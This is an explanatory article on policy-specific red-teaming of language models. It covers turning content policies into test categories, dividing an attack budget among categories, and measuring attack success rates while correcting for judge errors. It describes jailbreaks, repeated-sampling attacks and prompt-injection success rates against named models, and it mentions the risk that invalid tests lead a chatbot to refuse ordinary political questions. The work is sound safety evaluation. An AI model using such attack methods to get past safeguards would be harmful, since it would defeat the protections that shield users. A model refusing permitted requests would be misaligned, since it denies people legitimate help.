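# Policy-specific red-teaming of language models and how to prioritise categories for adversarial testing

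## What policy-specific red-teaming is and what must be decided

Red-teaming a language model means attacking it to find out where it misbehaves. Language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the companies that offer them publish rules against the models helping with fraud, self-harm, weapons and about a dozen other things. Policy-specific red-teaming measures a separate failure rate for each rule. For the fraud rule, for example, testers try to get the model to help with fraud and count how often they succeed.

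Attacks take time and money, so a testing team has to choose which categories to test most heavily, based on what it wants from the test. A plan that finds the most violations may leave the team knowing very little about the rule whose violation would do the most damage.

### The basic terms

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reports that by the 1960s the US military was using the term "red team" for the side that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour against an American "blue team". Computer security adopted the term, and AI developers took it from there. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a red team as a group of evaluators who search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. Feffer and colleagues compared six exercises and found that organisations tested for quite different things. Some organisations tested in a single round,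 while others used early rounds to decide which risk areas to examine more closely in later ones.

A content policy is a document that sets out which uses and outputs a developer or operator forbids. A policy category is one class of forbidden content or conduct, such as fraud or self-harm promotion. Policies differ in emphasis. Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, note that OpenAI stresses legal compliance and privacy, while Meta, as a social media company, addresses risks such as election interference.

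The target is whatever the testers attack, which includes filters, settings and the operator's standing instructions to the model (the "system prompt") as well as the model itself. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write a response as R = L(P; φ), where P is the prompt, L the system and φ its configuration. The configuration can greatly affect the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results on harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages. The model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of them through the programming interface with no system prompt, and to 99.53% on the consumer website, which has one. The failure rate was therefore about eleven times higher through the programming interface (5.33%) than on the website (0.47%).

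An attempt is one attack on the target and the response to it. A conversation with several turns counts as one attempt. A judge then decides whether the response violates the policy. The judge may be a person, a classifier (a model trained to sort text into classes) or another language model instructed to make this decision.

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful. Some researchers instead compute it as the share of attack goals achieved, where a goal is one particular thing the attacker wants from the target. The two figures can differ widely. If a tester makes five attempts on each of 20 fraud goals, and ten of the 100 attempts succeed across eight of the goals, the ASR is 10% by attempts and 40% by goals. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers in *What Counts as Attack Success?* and found an ASR in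 66 of them. The ASR needs careful interpretation, because identical outputs scored from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the judge.

A single ASR for a whole policy can also hide which categories a model handles badly. With no system prompt, Claude Fable 5.1 scored almost two percentage points below Anthropic's previous release, Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic attributes most of that gap to one area, illegal substances. A developer who saw only the overall figure would not know to work on that area.

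The last term is the team's budget, which may be measured in attempts, hours or money. People who know enough about chemistry or extremism to run the test and interpret the results are often scarce too.

### From open-ended attacks to policy categories

Early large-scale red-teaming of language models was open-ended rather than organised by category. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, recruited 324 US crowdworkers for Anthropic to get an AI assistant to say harmful things in conversation. The instructions offered a few example topics but otherwise left the theme open. At each turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, so each turn gave two chances to elicit a harmful reply. At the end the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The researchers collected 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes with various safety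 measures.

They then mapped the conversations by similarity of meaning. The attacks clustered by theme, and success seemed to differ between themes. Requests for advice on committing violence appeared to work more often than attempts to draw out offensive language. Policy-specific testing starts from this observation, because a single success rate describes a model poorly if success depends on theme.

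However, the data are a weak basis for comparing themes. Workers graded their own attacks, and reviewers who reread 1,000 of the conversations agreed only modestly on which attacks had succeeded. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Workers also chose their own subjects, so the number of attacks on a theme reflects what occurred to them and what they found easy. Nobody in the dataset tried to obtain malicious code, although the models had been trained partly on code. Feffer and colleagues see a general pattern in which crowdworkers short of time keep to risk areas where harmful output is easy to elicit, and harder areas may go untested.

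A policy with named categories is a partial remedy, because someone then has to attack each category. Reviewers in the 2022 study who labelled a sample of attacks using a list of 20 topics often chose "Other", so Ganguli and colleagues suggested combining a prepared taxonomy with open-ended attacks.

Earlier the same year, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had replaced the human attacker with a language model in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. This model writes test questions, the target answers them, and a classifier flags the harmful answers. They tested a chatbot built on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, for offensive language. It replied offensively to 3.7% of half a million generated questions, a total of 18,444 failures.

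Perez and colleagues then tried to improve the attacker through reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies. In the most aggressive version, more than 40% of its questions succeeded, an elevenfold rise. But the questions also became much less varied, with 78% containing the same word. The attacker repeatedly generated variations on one successful question, about what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

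In the same experiments, a one-sentence instruction was usually enough to make the attacker target a chosen topic. This makes it practical to generate separate attacks for each policy category.

Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) describes "Policy Vulnerability Testing", in which outside specialists probe the company's models on individual topics from its usage policy, such as Thorn on child safety. This testing starts out qualitative. Once the experts know what tends to work, a language model can produce hundreds or thousands of variations, enough to compute a success rate. Outside testers also publish rates by category. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the security startup Gray Swan, puts the chance that one attempt breaks the safeguards of Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, at 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons.

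### A fixed list or a policy

A tester who attacks a model on fraud has to decide what counts as a fraud attack. The older and simpler approach is to use a fixed list of forbidden requests. Wan and colleagues found that AdvBench, which has 520 entries, was the list that appeared most often in the papers they reviewed.

Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) call this example-based testing in *Jailbreak-Zero* and contrast it with policy-based testing. In example-based testing, the tester looks for a prompt t that makes the target carry out a listed behaviour b. The judge compares the response with b and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. In policy-based testing, a policy p replaces b. The prompt may target any behaviour that p forbids, which makes the space of possible attacks far larger, and the judge checks whether the response violates p.

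Hu and colleagues argue that no fixed list covers every real risk and that extending one is slow, particularly when policies change often. A developer can also train a model to refuse the listed requests, in which case a better score may reflect memorisation and be weak evidence of how the model handles reworded or unlisted requests. If testing is based on a policy instead, a new rule needs only a new description.

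Lists do have the advantage that everyone attacks the same goals. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) says that fixed suites help with comparison but argues that a red team should also discover new failures. Two teams that work from a policy's "fraud" category instead of a list may choose very different attacks, and their success rates will then depend as much on the team as on the target. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a red team's composition, its instructions and the number of attack rounds can significantly influence what it finds.

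The difference that matters most for planning is that a policy category, unlike a list, has no end. A team can always write another fraud attack, and the number of successes grows with the effort. Hu and colleagues deal with this by fixing the effort in advance. They generate 10,000 prompts for each policy and language, and check whether more than 1,000 distinct ones succeed. A team must decide whether to give every category an equal allowance, as they do, or divide the effort differently.

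### The allocation problem

Suppose a policy has K categories and the budget allows N attempts in total. An attempt in category i succeeds with probability pᵢ, which nobody knows beforehand. The team must choose how many attempts to make in each category, n₁, …, n_K, so that they add up to N. Each pᵢ applies to one target and one attack method, and changes when either changes. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which the tester divides a limited number of attempts among known attack methods rather than among policy categories.

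A good division has to be good for something, and there are four aims that a team might plausibly have.

It may want to find as many violations as possible, for instance because engineers need examples to train the next version against. It should then maximise the expected number of successes, n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + … + n_K p_K. Anyone with this aim should keep the invisibility questions in mind, since thousands of successes can come from one weakness.

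A company may instead want to estimate failure rates, for example to learn whether last month's fix worked or which of two models fails more often on self-harm. It then needs each measured rate to be close to the true pᵢ. Failed attacks count as evidence for this purpose just as successful ones do, so a long run of refusals is still useful.

Other teams look for new kinds of failure. Successful attempts that share a topic or weakness count as one kind, however many there are. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes work of this sort at Microsoft, where the red team explores harms that no benchmark covers yet. In one case, the team connected a persuasive model to speech software to see whether it could run a voice scam from start to finish.

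Alternatively, a team's main goal may be to reduce expected harm. It then needs to estimate severity and exposure as well as pᵢ. Severity is how much harm one successful violation would do, and exposure is how often real users are likely to try the category or reach it by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from possible consequences and working backwards to the attacks, and point out that the same model poses far more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing. Testing reduces harm only if somebody acts on the findings, so the team also has to ask which failures the developer can fix.

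There are signs that one plan won't serve all four aims. Hu and colleagues score their attacks on coverage of the policy categories, diversity of topics and resemblance to real users' messages, and report that raising one score often lowers another. They would favour coverage for discovering risks, diversity for producing safety training data, and resemblance to real messages for estimating how often a live product fails.

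Suppose a company tests its chatbot against four policy categories. It begins with a pilot, a first round of 100 attempts in each category.

| Category | Attempts | Successes | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Harassment | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Self-harm | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| Weapons | 100 | 0 | 0% |

The pilot found 42 violations in 400 attempts, an overall rate of 10.5%. This is close to the rate for harassment but far from the rates for the other three categories. The company can make 1,000 more attempts and must decide how to divide them among the categories.

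The counts alone are not enough to decide this. Thirty fraud successes could come from thirty separate weaknesses or from one weakness found thirty times. Zero successes on weapons could mean the chatbot never fails there, but the same result would be unsurprising if it failed once in every 200 attempts. The table doesn't record severity or exposure, so it can't be used to weigh a fraudulent email against instructions for a weapon. All 400 attempts also tested categories that the company had already listed.

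## Turning a written policy into testable categories

Someone had to decide what counted as fraud, harassment, self-harm or a weapons violation before the company could run its pilot. Published policies rarely settle this, because companies write them for users. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* regulates what people do with its products, and some of its prohibitions, such as those on paying with a stolen card or opening a new account to get round a ban, don't concern what the model writes. A red team therefore has to pick out the rules that a response can break and rewrite each one as a description of the forbidden response.

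### From a policy sentence to a test goal

Financial advice is a harmless example. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers to build or offer AI tools that give other people "tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Suppose a bank sets its own rule for its customer chatbot: "The assistant must not give financial advice that requires a licence." A tester can't work from this sentence alone, because licensing law differs between countries and "advice" could mean anything from explaining what a pension is to picking a share.

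The bank can take most of the definition it needs from Anthropic's list of high-risk uses, which includes personalised recommendations to buy, sell, hold or allocate among specific investment products, such as funds or annuities. The list excludes general information, such as how investing works, that is not tailored to the individual's circumstances. Anthropic allows personalised recommendations if a qualified person reviews them first. The bank's chatbot replies without human review, so the bank forbids these recommendations altogether.

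A judge then needs a criterion for deciding whether a response is a violation. The bank might count a violation when the response recommends an action, names a product or a split between products, and bases the recommendation on what the user has said about themselves. Explaining that index funds spread money over many companies would be allowed, but telling a 60-year-old customer to move half her savings into a named bond fund would be a violation.

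If that second reply ended with a warning to consult a professional, it would be acceptable under the test standard of MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) sets out this standard, under which annotators check only whether a response contains advice and whether it contains a disclaimer, not whether the advice is true. *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a general scoring scale that gives detailed help with a risky activity the worst score, even with an ethical disclaimer. Two teams could therefore report very different failure rates for "financial advice" from identical responses. The bank decides that a disclaimer makes no difference and writes that down.

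Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025), most of them at Bloomberg, argue that specialised rules like this one get less research attention than they need. They say academic work focuses more on general qualities such as toxicity and bias than on systems built for particular domains.

The bank next divides its rule into subcategories. It could do this by product, with one for shares and funds, another for digital assets and a third for annuities. It then writes test goals for each, such as getting the chatbot to say how a particular retiree should divide her savings between two named funds.

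A test goal needs enough detail for the target to make an actual decision and for a judge to see whether it did. Zeng and colleagues describe how one of their prompts began as a bare request to determine a client's loan eligibility. The final version gives the client a name, a $50,000 loan request, a credit score of 720, an income of $75,000 and a debt-to-income ratio of 30%. Language models drafted the prompts, and people typically edited each one two or three times.

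### Published taxonomies

Few teams write every category from scratch. Hu and colleagues took their categories from Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for unsafe content, which comes with a definition for each one. The table compares Llama Guard's categories with three other lists.

| Taxonomy | Where the categories come from | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | The hazard list of a safety classifier | 14 categories |
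| AIR-Bench 2024 | 8 government regulatory frameworks and 16 company policies | 314 categories, grouped into 45, then 16, then 4 |
| AILuminate | Consensus in an open MLCommons working group | 12 hazards in 3 groups |
| Anthropic's usage policy | One laboratory's rules for its users | 15 general headings, 11 areas of high-risk recommendation, 6 kinds of high-risk physical action |

Zeng and colleagues built the largest of these because they suspected that earlier benchmarks relied too much on previous literature and intuition. The three benchmarks they checked covered 12, 23 and 32 of their 45 mid-level categories. All three left out automated decision-making, such as deciding who gets a loan, although regulators in the EU, the US and China all address it. These gaps are a good argument for starting from written rules, but the rules they used date from 2024 or earlier, and companies have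 since rewritten theirs.

Later catalogues are much larger. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) added about 200 categories, bringing the total to more than 1,700 coded risks. People use the repository to compare risk frameworks, but it would make a poor test plan because 1,000 attempts would not test every entry even once.

MLCommons has kept its list of hazards short. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Mattson, 2024) presented 13 hazard categories, seven of which had tests. Version 1.0 has 12 and tests them all, with 1,000 prompts per hazard in a practice set and another 1,000 in a confidential official set. MLCommons' *AILuminate Benchmark* page still lists 12, and its draft benchmark for measuring how far a system's safety falls under deliberate attack uses the same hazards. Two of the 12, sexual content and specialised advice, are "contextual",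 so a tester may drop them where the application permits such content.

Lists of similar length can group the same harms differently. AILuminate puts fraud, drug crimes, arson and hacking together under "nonviolent crimes", while Anthropic has separate headings for fraud and for attacks on computer systems. A model that was weak on fraud but strong on the rest could look acceptable in AILuminate's combined category but poor in Anthropic's fraud category.

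### How finely to divide a category

The pilot's harassment result, 10 successes in 100 attempts, could hide a weak spot in the same way. Suppose the company had split harassment into five subcategories and made 20 attempts in each.

| Subcategory | Successes in 20 attempts | Measured ASR | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 5 | 25% | 17.5% |
| Public humiliation | 2 | 10% | 10% |
| Group harassment | 2 | 10% | 10% |
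| Workplace bullying | 1 | 5% | 7.5% |
| Stalking | 0 | 0% | 5% |

The 10% average hid what now looks like a problem with threats. But with only 20 attempts, one extra success raises a rate by five percentage points, so part of the gap between threats and stalking may be luck. Finer categories make this worse because each gets fewer attempts. Split evenly, 1,000 attempts would give about 22 to each of AIR-Bench's 45 mid-level categories, but only about three to each of its 314 lowest-level categories.

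AIR-Bench has 5,694 prompts, or about 18 per bottom-level category. That number overstates how thoroughly each category is tested, because Zeng and colleagues wrote only five to ten base prompts per category and produced the rest by rewording them in uncommon dialects or adding appeals to authority. They compared benchmarks at the 45-category level, as a balance between specific and general.

Statisticians have a compromise called partial pooling, which produced the last column of the table. It treats each subcategory as probably similar to its siblings, and mixes its own result with the rate of the parent category:

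estimate = (s + kμ) / (n + k)

Here s is the number of successes in the subcategory, n the number of attempts, and μ the parent's rate. The constant k is the weight given to the parent's rate, measured in attempts. With k = 20, the estimate for threats is (5 + 20 × 0.10) / (20 + 20), or 17.5%. The estimate for stalking rises from 0% to 5%, which is more believable than a failure rate of zero. The parent's rate matters less as the subcategory gets more attempts. With 50 successes in 200 attempts, the estimate for threats would be 23.6%, close to the measured 25%.

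The team can estimate k from how much the subcategories differ. If all five had a true rate of 10%, chance alone would give their measured rates a variance of about 0.1 × 0.9 / 20 = 0.0045. The variance in the table is 0.00875, about 1.9 times as much. In the usual model, where the true rates follow a beta distribution around the parent's rate, this ratio should be about 1 + (n − 1)/(k + 1), which gives a k of roughly 20. Subcategories that differed more would produce a smaller k and less pooling. With only five subcategories, the company shouldn't put much trust in the exact value, because a spread this wide would appear about one time in ten even if all five true rates were identical.

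Pooling also depends on choosing a sensible parent category. Anthropic's heading on cruel and abusive conduct covers the promotion of suicide, bullying and the glorification of animal cruelty. If a model handles bullying well and suicide badly, pooling the two would understate the failure rate for suicide, which matters more. It is safer to group subcategories that are likely to fail together, even if the policy lists them under different headings, and to publish the raw counts next to the pooled estimates.

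A category is worth splitting if the team would act differently on the results for each part. For example, a company has a reason to test threats and workplace bullying separately if different engineers would fix them, or if one does much more damage than the other.

### Test goals that do not break the rule

A well-chosen category is of little use if its test goals fall outside it. Chouldechova and colleagues found a clear case of this in Chu and colleagues' evaluation of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 supposedly harmful prompts, ten for each of 16 categories taken from companies' usage policies. They reported that jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 succeeded most often in the "Political Activities" category, at a rate of over 80%, even though OpenAI explicitly prohibited such uses.

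Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten political prompts with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time, which banned political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials personalised to or targeted at specific demographics. They judged that complying would clearly violate the policy for one prompt, would be borderline for seven, and would clearly not violate it for two.

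Many of the prompts asked whether the model could do a task, but a proper test would have asked it to do the task. Others left out details that the rule depends on. One asked for persuasive scripts for calling constituents without saying who the constituents were or what the campaign was about. Meta's Llama 3 answered with a generic template that had blanks for the candidate's name and office, which is hard to call material targeted at a demographic. Llama 3 asked for more information on the two prompts that Chouldechova and colleagues cleared. It refused the only prompt they considered a clear violation, which was about targeting undecided voters.

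The seven borderline verdicts are debatable because OpenAI's policy also forbade "facilitating" these activities, and a strict reader could say that general instructions for building a lobbying tool facilitate lobbying. Even on that reading, a success rate above 80% is weak evidence that the models were unusually prone to political misuse. The same evaluation's adult content category included a request for tips on using adult dating apps.

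It's easy to see how such goals inflate a rate. Let v be the share of goals that would really break the rule, p the success rate on those, and c the rate at which the target answers the others. If the judge counts every compliant answer as a success, then

measured rate = vp + (1 − v)c

A helpful model answers nearly all harmless questions, so c is close to 1. If 60% of the goals are valid and the model fails on only 2% of those, the measured rate is still about 41%.

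The mistake also skews how the company divides its later testing. Suppose it adds political campaigning to its pilot, uses goals like these, and records 80 successes in 100 attempts. If it divides its next 1,000 attempts in proportion to the measured success rates, politics will get 656 and fraud will get 246, down from the 714 fraud would have had without the politics category. Engineers may also respond to the 80% success rate by training the chatbot to refuse ordinary questions about politics.

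As an easy precaution, two people can read every goal before the pilot and ask whether a response that did exactly what it describes would break the written rule. They can delete any goal for which the answer is no and rewrite the doubtful ones, for instance by naming the campaign and the voters it wants to reach.

Valid goals may still be harder in one category than in another. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to setting a beginner's test in adult content and a graduate-level one in hate speech, and they note that current practice has no principled way to even out the difficulty. They see a clear basis for comparison if the goals in each category come from real users' harmful requests, since the rates then measure how often the system fails in ordinary use. A company that has not yet launched its product has no such requests.

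### Borderline content, overlaps and policy changes

Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who design or use red-teaming datasets. They argue that testers construct harmfulness through their choice of prompts, categories and metrics, rather than discovering it as a fixed fact. This is most obvious with borderline content, for which Ghosh and colleagues give annotators some rules. General information that anyone could look up is acceptable unless the user has shown malicious intent, but assembling it into a plan of action may not be. The assistant may not encourage a bank robbery, but a character in a story may. Annotators tend to mark truly ambiguous content as benign, and flag a response for further review if they can't decide.

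Scoring ambiguous cases leniently lowers the measured success rate of attacks and scoring them strictly raises it, so a team should count these cases separately. If 10 attempts in 100 clearly succeed and another six are borderline, a range of 10% to 16% is more informative than either figure alone. The team should also include some permitted requests that resemble forbidden ones. If the bank's judge flags an explanation of how annuities work, the criterion is too broad or the judge is misapplying it.

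Categories also overlap. In Anthropic's policy, fake personas appear under both disinformation and deceptive campaigns, and malware appears under both computer security and fraud. A team that tests each heading separately may waste effort finding the same weakness twice. Scoring rules for overlapping categories also differ. AILuminate assigns each prompt to one hazard, but its annotators mark a response unacceptable if it falls under any hazard, so a hateful reply to a fraud prompt would count as a failure on a fraud test. Hu and colleagues have the judge check only the policy under attack, so they would count the same reply as safe. A team can avoid both problems by assigning each goal to one category and recording every rule that the response breaks.

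The rules also change between rounds of testing. OpenAI's changelog has 14 entries from February 2021 to October 2026. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* quotes an earlier version of the licensed-advice rule, which banned the "provision of tailored advice" that requires a licence. The current wording is about building or offering tools that advise others, so on its face it no longer covers someone who asks ChatGPT about their own savings.

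Anthropic's and OpenAI's current policies differ considerably on political content. Anthropic changed its political rules in 2025, as Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* reported. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy* gives 12 November 2026 as the effective date of the current version. Its section on democratic processes mostly covers deception and interference, such as fabricated endorsements and false information about voting. OpenAI still prohibits political campaigning and lobbying as such. An honest call script for a candidate would therefore plausibly violate OpenAI's policy but probably be acceptable under Anthropic's.

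A team can limit the damage by recording which policy version each result refers to and keeping the responses. If the bank later decides that a disclaimer is enough, its judge can rescore the old responses under the new criterion. If the bank extends the rule to tax advice, it will need new goals and new attempts, because nobody asked the chatbot about tax the first time.

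## Measuring the attack success rate of one category

The company's pilot recorded 30 successes in 100 fraud attempts. The 30% rate is exact for those attempts, but the company will use it to estimate something wider, such as how often fraud attacks on its chatbot succeed in general, so it has to define that wider quantity. Chouldechova and colleagues explain the difficulty with a drug trial. Suppose 65% of patients survive on a new drug and 40% on the standard treatment. If the first figure covers two years and the second covers three, nobody can tell from them which treatment is better, however many patients took part. The researchers argue that comparisons of ASRs often have the same flaw.

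### What an ASR estimates

In their framework, a tester defines the quantity that an ASR measures by making four choices. The success criterion determines which responses count as violations. The distribution of goals specifies what attackers want and how often each goal comes up. The conditions specify what an attacker knows and may do, such as whether they can change the system prompt. The aggregation is the rule for combining individual attempts into one number.

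With one attempt per goal, the true attack success probability is

α = Pr[s(L(P); P) = 1]

Here P is a random prompt from the distribution of goals, and s equals 1 if the response L(P) really breaks the policy. Nobody can observe s directly at scale, so a judge J estimates it. The ASR estimates α from a limited sample of goals scored by this imperfect judge.

For its fraud category, the company might define α as the chance that one message, sent through the public website, draws a response that breaks the current fraud rule, averaged over a list of goals written by fraud investigators. If it later tests through the programming interface, or lets attackers try ten times, it estimates a different α. Two ASRs can be compared if their αs are sensible to compare and each ASR measures its own α well. Test goals that don't break the rule and mistakes by the judge both make an ASR less accurate.

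### One attempt or many

The choice of aggregation can change an ASR more than the choice of attack. In a study examined by Chouldechova and colleagues, Huang and colleagues reported that their method achieved 89% of its goals on Meta's Llama 2, compared with 31% for an established attack called GCG. The new method sampled 392 responses per goal, eight under each of 49 model settings. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the goal counted as achieved if the judge accepted that response. GCG, which searches for a string of characters to append to a prompt, was judged on one response per goal.

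If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1% and k = 392, this is about 98%. A target that withstands 99 of every 100 attempts therefore looks almost defenceless under a best-of-392 rate. That rate may well be the right one for a persistent attacker with an automated script, but it can't be compared with a single-attempt rate.

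Repeating a request without disguising it is a strong attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues' evaluation 50 times, with the randomness of the responses increased. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best jailbreak in the original evaluation scored 88%, though with a different judge.

The formula assumes that all goals are equally hard, which is rarely true. Suppose two categories both have a per-attempt ASR of 2%. In the first, every goal succeeds on 2% of attempts. In the second, one goal in ten succeeds on 20% of attempts and the others never succeed. After 50 attempts per goal, the best-of-50 rate is about 64% in the first category and 10% in the second.

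Gray Swan measured how often attackers could hijack Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, with instructions hidden in the text it processes. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, they succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. Some attacks evidently had a much lower chance of success than average, and repeating them helped little.

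This also means that a ranking based on single attempts may not hold for repeated ones. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The one that did worse on the first attempt had overtaken the other by the fifteenth. The paper attributes such reversals to how success probabilities vary across goals. The best-of-k rate is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k over all goals, where pᵢ is the probability that a single attempt at goal i succeeds. An attack with a small chance of success on many goals therefore gains more from repetition than one that does very well on a few goals and fails on the rest.

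Trying many attack templates on the same goals and reporting only the best one also inflates the measured success rate. Suppose 20 templates all have a true success rate of 10%, and a team tests each on 50 goals. The best will typically score about 18% by luck alone. Retesting the best template on new goals removes this bias.

### Errors by the judge

So far the judge has been perfect. Real judges make two kinds of mistake, and two rates describe them. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real violations that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of other responses that it flags by mistake. A flagged response is either a violation that the judge caught or a false alarm, so

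expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose the chatbot's true rate on self-harm is 2%, and the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05. Most people would call that a good judge. In 1,000 attempts, the company should expect these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real violations | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Other responses | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

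The measured ASR is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and 49 of the 67 flagged responses (73%) are false alarms. The judge wrongly flags only one harmless response in 20, but harmless responses outnumber violations 49 to 1. In a category with a true rate of 30%, the same judge would give a measured ASR of 30.5%. False alarms distort the measured ASR most where violations are rare, which is often where a company has worked hardest on safety.

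Best-of-k rates make this worse, because one false alarm is enough for a goal to count as achieved. If its errors were independent, a judge with an FPR of 0.8% would wrongly mark about 96% of perfectly defended goals as achieved after 392 attempts at each. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this problem in practice, using more than 6,000 human labels. In one comparison, the attack that relied on mass sampling had the highest ASR before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses per goal instead of stopping at the first.

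Its main finding, that judges do little better than a coin flip, needs careful interpretation because people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged, which left out the easy refusals. Judges would look much more accurate on the full output of a test, although the false alarms would remain.

### Correcting the estimate

If the company knows both error rates, it can solve the equation for α:

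α = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) gives back 2%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for tests with known error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the same formula for a model's failure rate, and notes that the formula assumes the judge is better than random guessing, meaning its TPR is above its FPR.

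The company has to estimate both rates from responses that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the variance of the corrected estimate. In the notation used here, it is

[ASR(1 − ASR)/n + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

where n is the number of attempts, m₀ the number of labelled harmless responses and m₁ the number of labelled violations. With 1,000 attempts and 200 labelled responses of each kind, the 95% interval for the corrected 2% runs from zero to about 6%. The company has removed the bias but still can't say whether the chatbot fails often or hardly ever.

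Nearly four fifths of that variance comes from the FPR term, and the TPR term contributes almost nothing. When violations are rare, labelling more harmless responses therefore reduces it far more than labelling more violations. Lee and colleagues propose using a small first batch of labels to decide how to split the rest between the two.

When a violation is rare, it is often simpler to have people read every flagged response, here 67, and discard the false alarms. That leaves 18 confirmed violations in 1,000 attempts, and dividing that rate by the TPR of 0.90 gives 2% again. This takes 67 readings instead of 400, and the 95% interval is now about 1.3% to 3.1% if the TPR is accurate. The company still needs a separate set of known violations to measure the TPR.

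The correction can also fail visibly by giving a negative attack success rate, as it does if the judge flags 2 of 100 self-harm responses and its estimated FPR is 5%. This may be due to chance, or the judge may have a lower FPR on self-harm responses than on the responses used to measure it.

### Why each category needs its own error rates

Wan and colleagues show how much judges differ. Of the 76 papers in their review, only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none and 18 left the definition to the judge model. The team ran GCG with AdvBench's 520 requests against Llama 2 and Llama 3, then applied eight judges from these papers to the same outputs. The first author also labelled all 1,040 responses by hand and found that 48 attacks (4.6%) had succeeded. The error rates below are calculated from the team's counts of misses and false alarms.

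| Judge | Missed, of 48 | False alarms, of 992 | TPR | FPR | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching of refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 85% | 2.7% | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 94% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 56% | 0.6% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 27% | 4.5% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o, scale, no stated criteria | 16 | 16 | 67% | 1.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no stated criteria | 10 | 12 | 79% | 1.2% | 4.8% |
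| GPT-4o, scale, stated criteria | 7 | 24 | 85% | 2.4% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, stated criteria | 9 | 8 | 81% | 0.8% | 4.5% |

The judges' attack success rates differed most on the 520 responses from Llama 3, ranging from 1.9% with the HarmBench classifier to 7.7% with OpenAI Moderation. Llama 3 would have seemed safer than Llama 2 under the HarmBench classifier and less safe under OpenAI Moderation, although the human labels show little difference between the two models.

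A judge can get the overall attack success rate (ASR) right while misjudging individual responses. GPT-4o, using a scale without criteria, matched the human figure of 4.6% exactly because it happened to make 16 misses and 16 false alarms. The match also depended on counting scores of 3 or more out of 5 as successes. Counting only the top score would have cut the ASR to 1.3%.

For policy-specific testing, the distribution of errors across categories matters most. OpenAI Moderation has no misinformation category, and 23 of its 35 misses were answers to misinformation requests, such as requests for fake news. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama 3, and 14 of those misses were also misinformation. OpenAI Moderation also wrongly flagged 34 Llama 3 responses, nearly all of them refusals, mostly to explain bombs or weapons. A company that used OpenAI Moderation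 as its judge would underestimate its misinformation problem and overestimate its weapons problem, and applying a single correction to the whole policy would not fix either error.

The study is a limited guide to any particular judge because it used one list of requests and one annotator, who sometimes lacked the knowledge to check a claim. A different annotator might label some cases differently, particularly fake news that could pass for a joke.

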